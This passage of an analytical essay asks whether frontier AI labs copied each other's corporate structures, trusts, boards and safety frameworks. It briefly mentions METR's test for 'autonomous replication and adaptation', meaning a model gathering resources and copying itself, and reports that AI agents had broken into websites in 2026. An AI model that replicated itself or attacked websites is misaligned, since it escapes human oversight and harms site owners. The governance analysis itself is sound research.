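| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 2015 | To benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | 2019 | To raise more money than donors would give |
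| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | 2021 | Legal protection if profit and public benefit conflict |
| xAI | Benefit corporation (Nevada) | 2023 | To have a positive effect on society and the environment |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | May 2024 | None announced |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary corporation | June 2024 | To protect its work from short-term commercial pressure (said of its business model, not its legal form) |
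| Thinking Machines Lab | Public benefit corporation | February 2025 | None given at launch |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (Delaware) under a nonprofit | October 2025 | To raise money on conventional terms |

The only form in the table that put a fixed limit on investors' returns was OpenAI's capped-profit company, which no longer exists. Its disappearance is what Hermle and Leicht's argument predicts. Investors have funded both benefit corporations and ordinary companies, so a lab that promises to put safety first can raise money in either form. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion without the benefit form within three months of its launch, before it had a product.

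### Unusual terms that investors accepted

The argument is weaker for terms that restrict investors' power rather than their returns. OpenAI's investors had already accepted some such terms in 2019. Lawfare reports that every investor in the capped-profit company saw a statement in its operating agreement that the company existed to advance the nonprofit's mission. However, those investors were putting in much smaller sums, and they gave up little by accepting a cap of 100 times their money.

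Anthropic's stock-market listing involved far more money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described Anthropic as about to become the most valuable public benefit corporation. Earlier listed ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, were far smaller. New shareholders got one vote per share, but the co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic's trust has a say in filling a majority of the board's seats.

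Investors still bought the shares when Anthropic sold them on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, above the range it had proposed. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81.3 billion, the most any company had initially raised in an IPO. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows.

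It is hard to say how much investors disliked these terms, because nobody can observe what they would have paid for shares in Anthropic if it had ordinary governance. Many investors were also used to technology companies whose founders control the votes. A body that can overrule investors for the sake of a mission is rarer. Fortune, reporting on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had one: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

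Investors may also have expected Anthropic's mission to cost them very little. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down in the filing both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

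Companies that supply computing power can put pressure on a lab even without voting shares. Anthropic has issued non-voting shares, mainly to strategic business partners. A cloud company that holds only these can't vote out Anthropic's directors, but it can bargain over the price and supply of computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A lab with contracts of that size needs a lot of revenue whatever its legal form, and that need may limit its choices more than any shareholder vote.

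### OpenAI's delayed listing

In September 2026, OpenAI seemed to put safety ahead of its shareholders. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company would not list its shares that year, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company had put up with it so that it could make decisions for the sake of the mission that weren't obviously good for business or shareholders.

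His comments came at a time of unusual alarm, after AI agents had broken into websites and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in protest. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development the day after the interview. Staying private probably made it easier for OpenAI to slow down, since it didn't have to explain every delay to public shareholders.

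But OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, according to a New York Times report that Ma cites. Its main concern then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after their listing and then fallen sharply. Markets were still unsettled in September because of the war with Iran. Altman may have been sincere about safety, but he also had a good commercial reason to delay.

The delay also didn't cut off OpenAI's funding. SoftBank had agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion in three $10 billion installments. Its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows that SoftBank paid the second in July and planned to pay the third on 1 October. Existing shareholders had to wait longer to sell their stock on the open market, but they kept their full claim on profits. Hermle and Leicht's claim is about commitments that reduce returns, so this case doesn't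 contradict it. A better test would be whether investors keep funding a lab after its safety rules have cost it a lot of revenue.

### Why the benefit corporation spread

Investor demand is the best explanation for the end of OpenAI's profit cap. OpenAI's funding agreements set deadlines with financial consequences for missing them, and the company said that investors needed conventional shares. This evidence is much stronger than any we have for the spread of safety frameworks, which rests mostly on dates and shared wording.

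But investors didn't need a benefit corporation, since an ordinary one would have given them the same shares. In May 2025, Altman admitted that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI chose the benefit form because it also wanted to keep its mission, and the attorneys general would have been unlikely to approve a plan that abandoned it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) describes the new company as more appealing to investors, which is true compared with the capped-profit company it replaced.

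Copying probably played a small part. In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI noted that many others were benefit corporations and said it would be able to raise money on terms "like others in this space". Anthropic's success at raising money in that form must have reassured OpenAI's leaders. However, OpenAI didn't adopt Anthropic's trust. It had proposed to give its nonprofit less power and kept the nonprofit in charge only after the attorneys general stepped in.

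The history of the capped-profit company also counts against copying. DiMaggio and Powell expected uncertain organisations to model themselves on successful ones, and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 OpenAI was the most visibly successful lab in the world. Yet none of the four other labs in the table copied its structure. The other labs also did not follow xAI when it returned to an ordinary form. This is a weak test, though, because hardly anyone knew about the change, and Fortune was still listing xAI as a benefit corporation a year later.

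The simplest explanation for the resemblance is that founders had few legal forms to choose from. A lab that wants to sell shares and also write a public purpose into its founding documents can use a benefit corporation without designing a new structure. The alternatives are an ordinary corporation, a nonprofit that can't sell shares, or a custom structure like the one OpenAI's investors rejected. If three labs picked at random from three forms, at least two of them would match 78% of the time. The labs didn't choose at random, but with so few options, a match between two of them is weak evidence that either imitated the other.

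Any company could have become a public benefit corporation, but most have not. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could ask its shareholders to approve the change, as the software company Veeva did in 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to serve humanity before they had much to sell, and they needed a legal form that let them keep telling investors that this was their aim.

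## The case for people and professional networks

Pressure from investors and attorneys general can explain much of the labs' legal forms, but neither group had much reason to care how a lab tests its models for bioweapons skills. Fairly few people did. Many of them had worked at OpenAI, and several labs took advice from the same nonprofit. If these people carried one way of managing risk from lab to lab, the labs' policies would look alike even if nobody had copied a rival's document. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure.

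Some of the method came from people at several labs working together. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with co-authors who included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. They proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results in decisions about training, release and security. Another co-author, Allan Dafoe, helped announce Google DeepMind's framework a year after the paper came out.

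### METR as a shared adviser

The nonprofit was METR, which was called ARC Evals until late 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had set up after leaving OpenAI.

A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general form of such policies. METR asked each developer to settle five questions: which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections would contain the risk, how to test for early warning signs, whether to pause if the protections weren't ready, and how outsiders could check that the developer had kept its word. METR also supplied sample language for each part. It credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and wording.

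Anthropic published first, but in its launch announcement it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own approach (Anthropic, 2023).

METR also had contacts outside the labs. It said it had been consulting several parties, and pointed to discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, Britain's technology secretary and a Californian state senator. OpenAI could therefore have got the idea from METR, from Anthropic or from the British government, which asked the labs about it that same month. Some apparent government pressure may also have started with METR's advice.

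The labs' wording helps to show how the idea spread. METR used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. It noted that companies had promised the White House to test for this ability under the name "self-replication". A lab working only from that promise would probably have used the White House's term, but OpenAI listed autonomous replication and adaptation among its four risks in October 2023, a month after METR's post. The phrase also appears in the passages that METR quotes from Magic's policy.

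METR's post doesn't account for every match. It separates the protections a developer needs before building a model from those it needs before releasing one, but it doesn't define the two risks as "possession" and "active use", which Anthropic and OpenAI both do. It also doesn't contain the six words that open both Anthropic's and Magic's lists of dangers. Unless METR's separate sample language supplied these phrases, OpenAI and Magic probably took them from Anthropic.

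OpenAI knew the general concept. As FAS observed, its framework has a similar structure to METR's outline but uses new terms. In a statement for the British summit, OpenAI said it would call its policy a Preparedness Framework rather than a Responsible Scaling Policy. It also said that an older body, the Deployment Safety Board, had some of the features people discussed for such policies. That board had reviewed GPT-4 before release, so OpenAI had some relevant experience of its own. OpenAI ran the board jointly with Microsoft, which may help explain why Microsoft's risk levels are so close to OpenAI's.

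METR's proposal included an exception for a cautious developer that thought its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them. In some scenarios, that developer might continue building more powerful models itself, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. This was an early competitor clause, so two labs that both have one may have taken it from METR rather than from each other.

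### From proposal to template

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that third parties would then compare the results. It did much of this comparison itself in its list of common elements. It also expected the people who carried out these policies to become valuable to regulators, partly as potential recruits.

By 2025 METR was writing complete example safety frameworks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, so any company can reuse its text. METR based it mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on its own list of common elements. It also wrote a simpler version for developers below the frontier, who would regularly check that their models stay under set capability limits. METR's *Published company policies* links to both examples and offers support to frontier labs, though METR says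 the examples are illustrations, not recommendations.

A company that fills in one of these templates will produce a policy that resembles its rivals' policies, even if it never reads theirs. METR will then find its common elements in that policy too. But all twelve companies had published frameworks before METR released its August 2025 example, so the example can only have influenced later revisions and newcomers.

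Expert networks can also spread a method to places where companies don't adopt it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI recommends testing biological risk with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of test questions. Anthropic used LAB-Bench to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers in Shanghai and San Francisco were therefore measuring biological risk in partly the same way, even though DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no frameworks.

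### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and agree on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the executive director wrote that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks".

That doesn't fit the dates well, at least for the Frontier Model Forum's public work. The Forum released its first technical report on frameworks on 22 April 2025, two months after Nvidia had become the twelfth company to publish a framework. In the announcement, the Forum said the series would draw on lessons from early adopters. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* gives its aims as refining the concept, establishing best practices and providing guidance. The Forum may have influenced its members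 privately before then, but the reports themselves could only affect revisions.

There is some sign that they have. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework lists the Forum's technical reports among its sources.

Forum members' frameworks are also more alike. In METR's December 2025 table, the six members average 8.8 of the nine common elements, compared with 6.0 for the six other publishers. METR based its list of elements on three members' frameworks, but the other three members still average 8.7. Membership may not be the cause, because the members are also among the largest companies, with more lawyers and more to lose from bad publicity. G42's framework has all nine elements, although G42 isn't a member.

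The Forum is an association of companies, whereas DiMaggio and Powell were mainly thinking of professions, whose members share training and credentials. AI safety has few formal credentials, but a new body might create some. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

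Some of the same people may be involved. The working group has considered Barnes and Christiano as scientific advisers, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the American government's AI testing centre, so he has ties to a lab, a regulator and the group that first proposed these policies. The White House had also told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it stepped in further. If the body sets common rules, both professional and government pressure will support them, which will make it even harder to tell whether one lab is copying another.

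### What people took with them when they moved

People who change employers can bring a policy with them, or a reason to avoid it. The bank that Still and Strang studied tended to borrow from firms where its executives had worked. The best-known moves out of OpenAI mostly don't fit that pattern.

| People | Move | What they brought | What the new employer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other OpenAI staff | Founded Anthropic in 2021 | Research on large models and on training them with human feedback | Rejected OpenAI's capped-profit structure |
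| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 | Research on supervising models that may surpass their supervisors | Kept the framework it already had |
| Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy | Founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, June 2024 | The goal of building superintelligence safely | Chose an ordinary corporation with no early products |
| Holden Karnofsky | Joined Anthropic full-time, January 2025 | If-then commitments, which he had already helped METR to promote | Put him in charge of revising its framework |
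| Mira Murati, John Schulman and other former OpenAI staff | Launched Thinking Machines Lab, February 2025 | Experience of training models and running products | Chose a public benefit corporation |

Anthropic's founders could not have brought a safety framework with them, because no lab had one in 2021, but they did bring colleagues and research interests. In 2017, Dario Amodei, Leike and Christiano had written an influential paper on training AI with human preferences with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The four later worked at three labs and an outside advisory organization, so it isn't surprising that they described the risks in similar terms. Shalizi and Thomas identified this problem in observational studies of networks, where it is hard to tell whether connected people influenced each other or were already alike.

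Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When he resigned, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic to do similar research, but the company didn't announce a comparable promise about computing power. Anthropic's framework was already eight months old when he joined, so he can't have been its source.

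Karnofsky is the best example of a person spreading a governance idea. He ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. After working with METR in 2023, he promoted what he called if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay its work if necessary. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and he later joined the staff.

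But Anthropic had the policy before it hired Karnofsky. He spread the idea as an outside adviser, then spent about a year as an employee pushing to loosen the policy. He has taken significant responsibility for the 2026 revision, which he considers an improvement. The same person can therefore help spread a commitment and later help remove it. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, so his professional influence at Anthropic is hard to separate from his family connection.

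The founders of the two newer labs had seen OpenAI's framework in use, and Schulman had also spent about six months at Anthropic. Neither lab is among the twelve companies that had published a framework by July 2026. The two labs may have decided they didn't need one yet, since both started without frontier models. Still, experience at a lab with a framework wasn't enough to make these founders publish their own.

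Experts also move between the labs and the institutions that study them. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. He co-wrote the study that Ziosi (2026) presents in *Trust but Verify*, which examines how California is carrying out SB 53. He had earlier helped lead the expert report on frontier AI that the state's governor commissioned before the law passed. Anthropic is hiring someone who helped shape the rules it has to follow, which could bring its policies closer to what regulators expect without it imitating another lab.

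### More people have moved towards Anthropic

The best-known figures on staff flows come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public employment data. In its 2025 talent report, the firm estimated that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

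If policies spread mainly through hiring, Anthropic should have become more like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Instead, Anthropic's written framework seems to have influenced its rivals' frameworks. Imitation from a distance and shared advisers fit that pattern better than hiring does.

This is only a rough test. SignalFire counted engineers, but a handful of policy staff could matter far more to a safety framework. Its report appeared after the first three frameworks, so the flows may have been different when the labs wrote them. People who leave stay in touch with former colleagues and can pass ideas back to them. A ratio also doesn't show how many people moved.

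Judging by the figures, competition for the same researchers may be another source of similarity between the labs. Some researchers prefer an employer that takes catastrophic risk seriously, so a lab might publish a framework to attract them even if it had no interest in its rivals' policies. But researchers may also have gone to Anthropic for the pay, the colleagues or the prospect of valuable shares.

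### Pressure from employees

Employees have also tried to change their labs' governance directly. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Within five days the company had agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board.

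Employee pressure doesn't always favour stronger oversight. OpenAI's employees helped overturn the board's decision, but they did so to restore a chief executive whom the nonprofit's directors no longer trusted. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to resign much more credible, and many also stood to gain from a share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called on AI companies to stop using contracts that prevent staff from criticising them over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its framework not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.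 SB 53 later required large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

The letter addressed every lab at once, so labs could respond without copying one another. Its effect is uncertain, because OpenAI had already started releasing former employees from such agreements in May, after press reports about them, and legislators had their own reasons to protect whistleblowers.

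Former employees also opposed OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to submit arguments in Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan the following month, though pressure from the attorneys general probably mattered more.

### Why ownership and boards didn't travel

A researcher who changes labs can suggest a better test of a model's bioweapons skills in their first week, and managers can adopt it without asking shareholders. METR could also give several labs the same advice about thresholds without any change in their ownership. This helps explain why the labs' safety frameworks share so much vocabulary and method.

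Founders usually settle ownership and control when they start a company, and both are hard to change later. They can choose freely at first, but people who leave a company to start a rival were often unhappy with the old arrangement. The founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all knew how OpenAI's nonprofit worked, and none of them put a nonprofit in charge of their own company. Murati, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for part of the weekend after Altman's dismissal, reportedly holds enough board votes at Thinking Machines to outweigh all the other directors combined.

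## The case for separate origins: boards, trusts and charters

OpenAI's co-founders and former staff have started at least four other labs (Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab), and none of them put a nonprofit in charge. The labs may copy each other less than their similar safety frameworks suggest. On this view, labs that face the same problem reach similar answers on their own, and their structures stay different where their founders want different things. Boards are a good test of this because no law requires a lab to give up ordinary shareholder control, and METR's templates cover risk management, not who elects the directors.

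The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen found that the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew out of concern about AI safety. Yet OpenAI put a business under a nonprofit, Anthropic designed a trust, and xAI registered as a benefit corporation and gave up that status about a year later.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic planned its trust almost from the beginning. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the documents for its first major funding round, in 2021, already provided for a committee that would start electing directors in 2023. Before then, Anthropic reworked the design with John Morley, a Yale law professor, and lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, among others. It then turned the committee into a trust and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic promised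 that the directors elected by the trust would become a majority of the board within four years.

The trust has five seats. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's board chose the first five. Those five included Paul Christiano, who helped invent the safety framework, but only Neil Buddy Shah remains. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to work for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance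 rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written shortly before the company listed its shares, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out who elected each director.

| Who elected them | Seats | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Holders of common stock | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
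| Holders of voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust's directors a majority, as the business ethics professor Kingston notes. One of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive can normally break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, but it still hadn't in early October.

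The trust's powers beyond choosing directors are also unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But Anthropic's account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which would give the trust time to act through its directors. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the company denies in its stock-market filing that trustees have any authority over strategy or daily management. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, says he had found no explicit rule that lets the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

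### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the rules. Trustees and stockholders can agree to change the trust. Trustees and directors could also agree to change it until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time.

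Anthropic didn't say how large a majority of stockholders could override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the listing, objected that stockholders might therefore be able to abolish the trust fairly easily. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found some thresholds in an early version of the certificate, including one of 85% of the voting power. Changing the certificate's provisions on the trust also took the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two directors loyal to the trust could have blocked a change. But loops found nothing in the September 2026 certificate that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that the rule must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

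The listing changed who holds the votes. The seven co-founders' Class F share gives them a majority on general matters and in elections for the directors the trust doesn't choose. Other employees receive Class E stock, which Anthropic says can vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days, so the trust should become more powerful as they leave.

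The override may have made the trust acceptable to investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter call the override a "kill switch" and argue that giving outsiders power over investors is risky for the mission too. They say the guardians at Ben & Jerry's harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their purpose.

### Has any other lab adopted a trust?

No other frontier lab has. The closest thing is OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which is older than Anthropic.

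| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Planned in 2021 as a committee | Began in 2015 as OpenAI itself |
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| Financial stake in the company | None | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Direct power to stop a release | None announced | Yes, through its safety committee |

Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's nonprofit, so Anthropic's trust could be a revised copy of it. They kept the idea that people without ordinary shareholders' interests should choose directors, without requiring a charity to own the business. But DeepMind's founders also spent years trying to get a more independent legal structure from Google, which had bought their company in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. At least three groups of founders therefore wanted to keep powerful AI out of ordinary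 corporate control, and each tried a different method.

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt safety frameworks like its Responsible Scaling Policy, but wrote of its trust that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate." Eleven companies have since published frameworks, and none has set up a similar trust. This difference might mean that promoting a structure helps it spread, but governments also asked companies for frameworks and never for trusts.

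### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members used that power to remove Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two members were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Investors objected, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

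An independent review commissioned by OpenAI found that a breakdown in trust caused OpenAI's board crisis, which is often described as a fight about safety. Fortune reports that former directors later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. So we still don't know what would happen if a nonprofit board tried to stop a dangerous model. The crisis did show that a board's right to dismiss a chief executive gives it much less power when the staff can all move to the company's largest investor.

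In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee on its board, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general includes the committee's power to halt a release.

In most cases, Altman or someone he appoints still makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to overrule the advisory group. The committee can step in, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for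 profits". Kolter, as the committee's chair, does not sit on both boards. Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board as a non-voting observer.

### Did rivals learn from the crisis?

Anthropic's trust can't have been a response to the crisis at OpenAI. Anthropic had planned the trust since 2021, and its lawyers had described the stockholders' override three weeks before OpenAI dismissed Altman. Someone who knew only that the trust guards Anthropic's mission and that stockholders can override it might easily have guessed that Anthropic had learned from OpenAI's mistake.

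Anthropic may have learned two later changes from other labs. One is its board's safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI had such a committee first, so this is the best candidate for one lab copying another's board design. But banks have long had risk committees, and Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup, so Anthropic could have taken the idea from other industries or from lawyers. Anthropic also hasn't announced that its committee can halt a release, the power that makes OpenAI's committee unusual.

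The other change concerns the employees' stock. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision by threatening to quit. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff and founders can now reverse the trust's decisions by voting. Anthropic may have concluded that a board can't govern a lab against its researchers' will, and that researchers should therefore have a formal role. It hasn't given this as its reason, though, and a company that depends on a few thousand sought-after people might have reached the same conclusion without OpenAI's example.

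Founders have also protected their own control. Mira Murati has extra board votes at Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's founders have the Class F share. But technology founders were doing this long before 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic also plans to stagger its directors' terms once the founders' share is gone, so that shareholders can't replace the whole board in one year. Companies once used staggered boards, like poison pills, to discourage hostile takeovers.

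Anthropic therefore did borrow parts of its governance, but from listed companies in general. It may have done so through its lawyers. Wilson Sonsini, which helped to design the trust, also worked on the listing and advises many other technology companies. DiMaggio and Powell describe a similar process at WNET, whose consultants took the same few models from client to client.

### Companies with ordinary boards

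At Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, an ordinary corporate board is the highest authority on whether to release a model, and no outside body appoints directors to protect a mission. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose shareholders elect the directors, and Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of shares. Microsoft's shareholders have one vote per share.

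These companies were large businesses before frontier AI existed, so their origins easily explain the difference. All three published safety frameworks similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't change their boards, which matters more for the copying theory. The Future of Life Institute still can't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. For governance and accountability, its reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. Those grades also cover the treatment of whistleblowers, so they are only a rough guide to board design.

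The companies' safety frameworks show a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies and calculates what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among them on each point. That hypothetical company would get 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis, while the median real company gets 20% and 17%. The typical company therefore reaches about a quarter of the best available score on governance but over two-fifths on risk analysis. If companies were simply copying whatever worked best elsewhere, they should come closer to the best score on governance, which should be easier to copy because it needs no new science.

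### Charters and principles

OpenAI and Google published statements of principle two months apart in 2018. The two documents have different subjects, which makes imitation less likely than the timing suggests. OpenAI's Charter, from April, is about artificial general intelligence. It covers sharing the benefits, doing safety research, staying at the forefront and cooperating with other developers, and it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got there first. Google's AI Principles, from June, are about products and customers. They list seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy, and four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons, a ban it later dropped.

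OpenAI's Charter and Google's AI Principles also had different causes. OpenAI was a small nonprofit explaining what it would do if it, or someone else, came close to building a machine that could outperform people at most work. Google was responding to a protest by thousands of its employees over Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Nothing in OpenAI's Charter would have addressed those employees' objections, and Google had no reason to promise to help a competitor.

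Google's list looks much more like the general principles that Microsoft and others were publishing around that time, which emphasized fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. Those companies sold similar products and faced similar criticism. They may also have read each other's lists, but these words are so common in writing about technology ethics that sharing them is weak evidence of copying.

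### Documents on model behaviour

More recent documents, which describe how a lab wants its models to behave, show clear evidence of borrowing, at least early on. In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a list of principles that the model used during training to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic said it had drawn on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules that DeepMind had written for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. The admission deserves weight because Anthropic gained little by crediting a competitor.

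OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later, with the same purpose as the constitution but in a different form. It contains rules, default behaviours and worked examples, and it ranks OpenAI's own rules first, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on the model and then those from users. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution, in which it mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgement. Under this constitution, Anthropic receives the most trust, followed by business customers and then users.

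The two companies would probably have arrived at the same ranking without any contact, though one could have copied the other. Both sell their models to businesses, which then offer them to the public. Each company therefore has to decide what happens when a business's instructions conflict with a customer's, and neither is likely to let a business or a customer override its safety rules.

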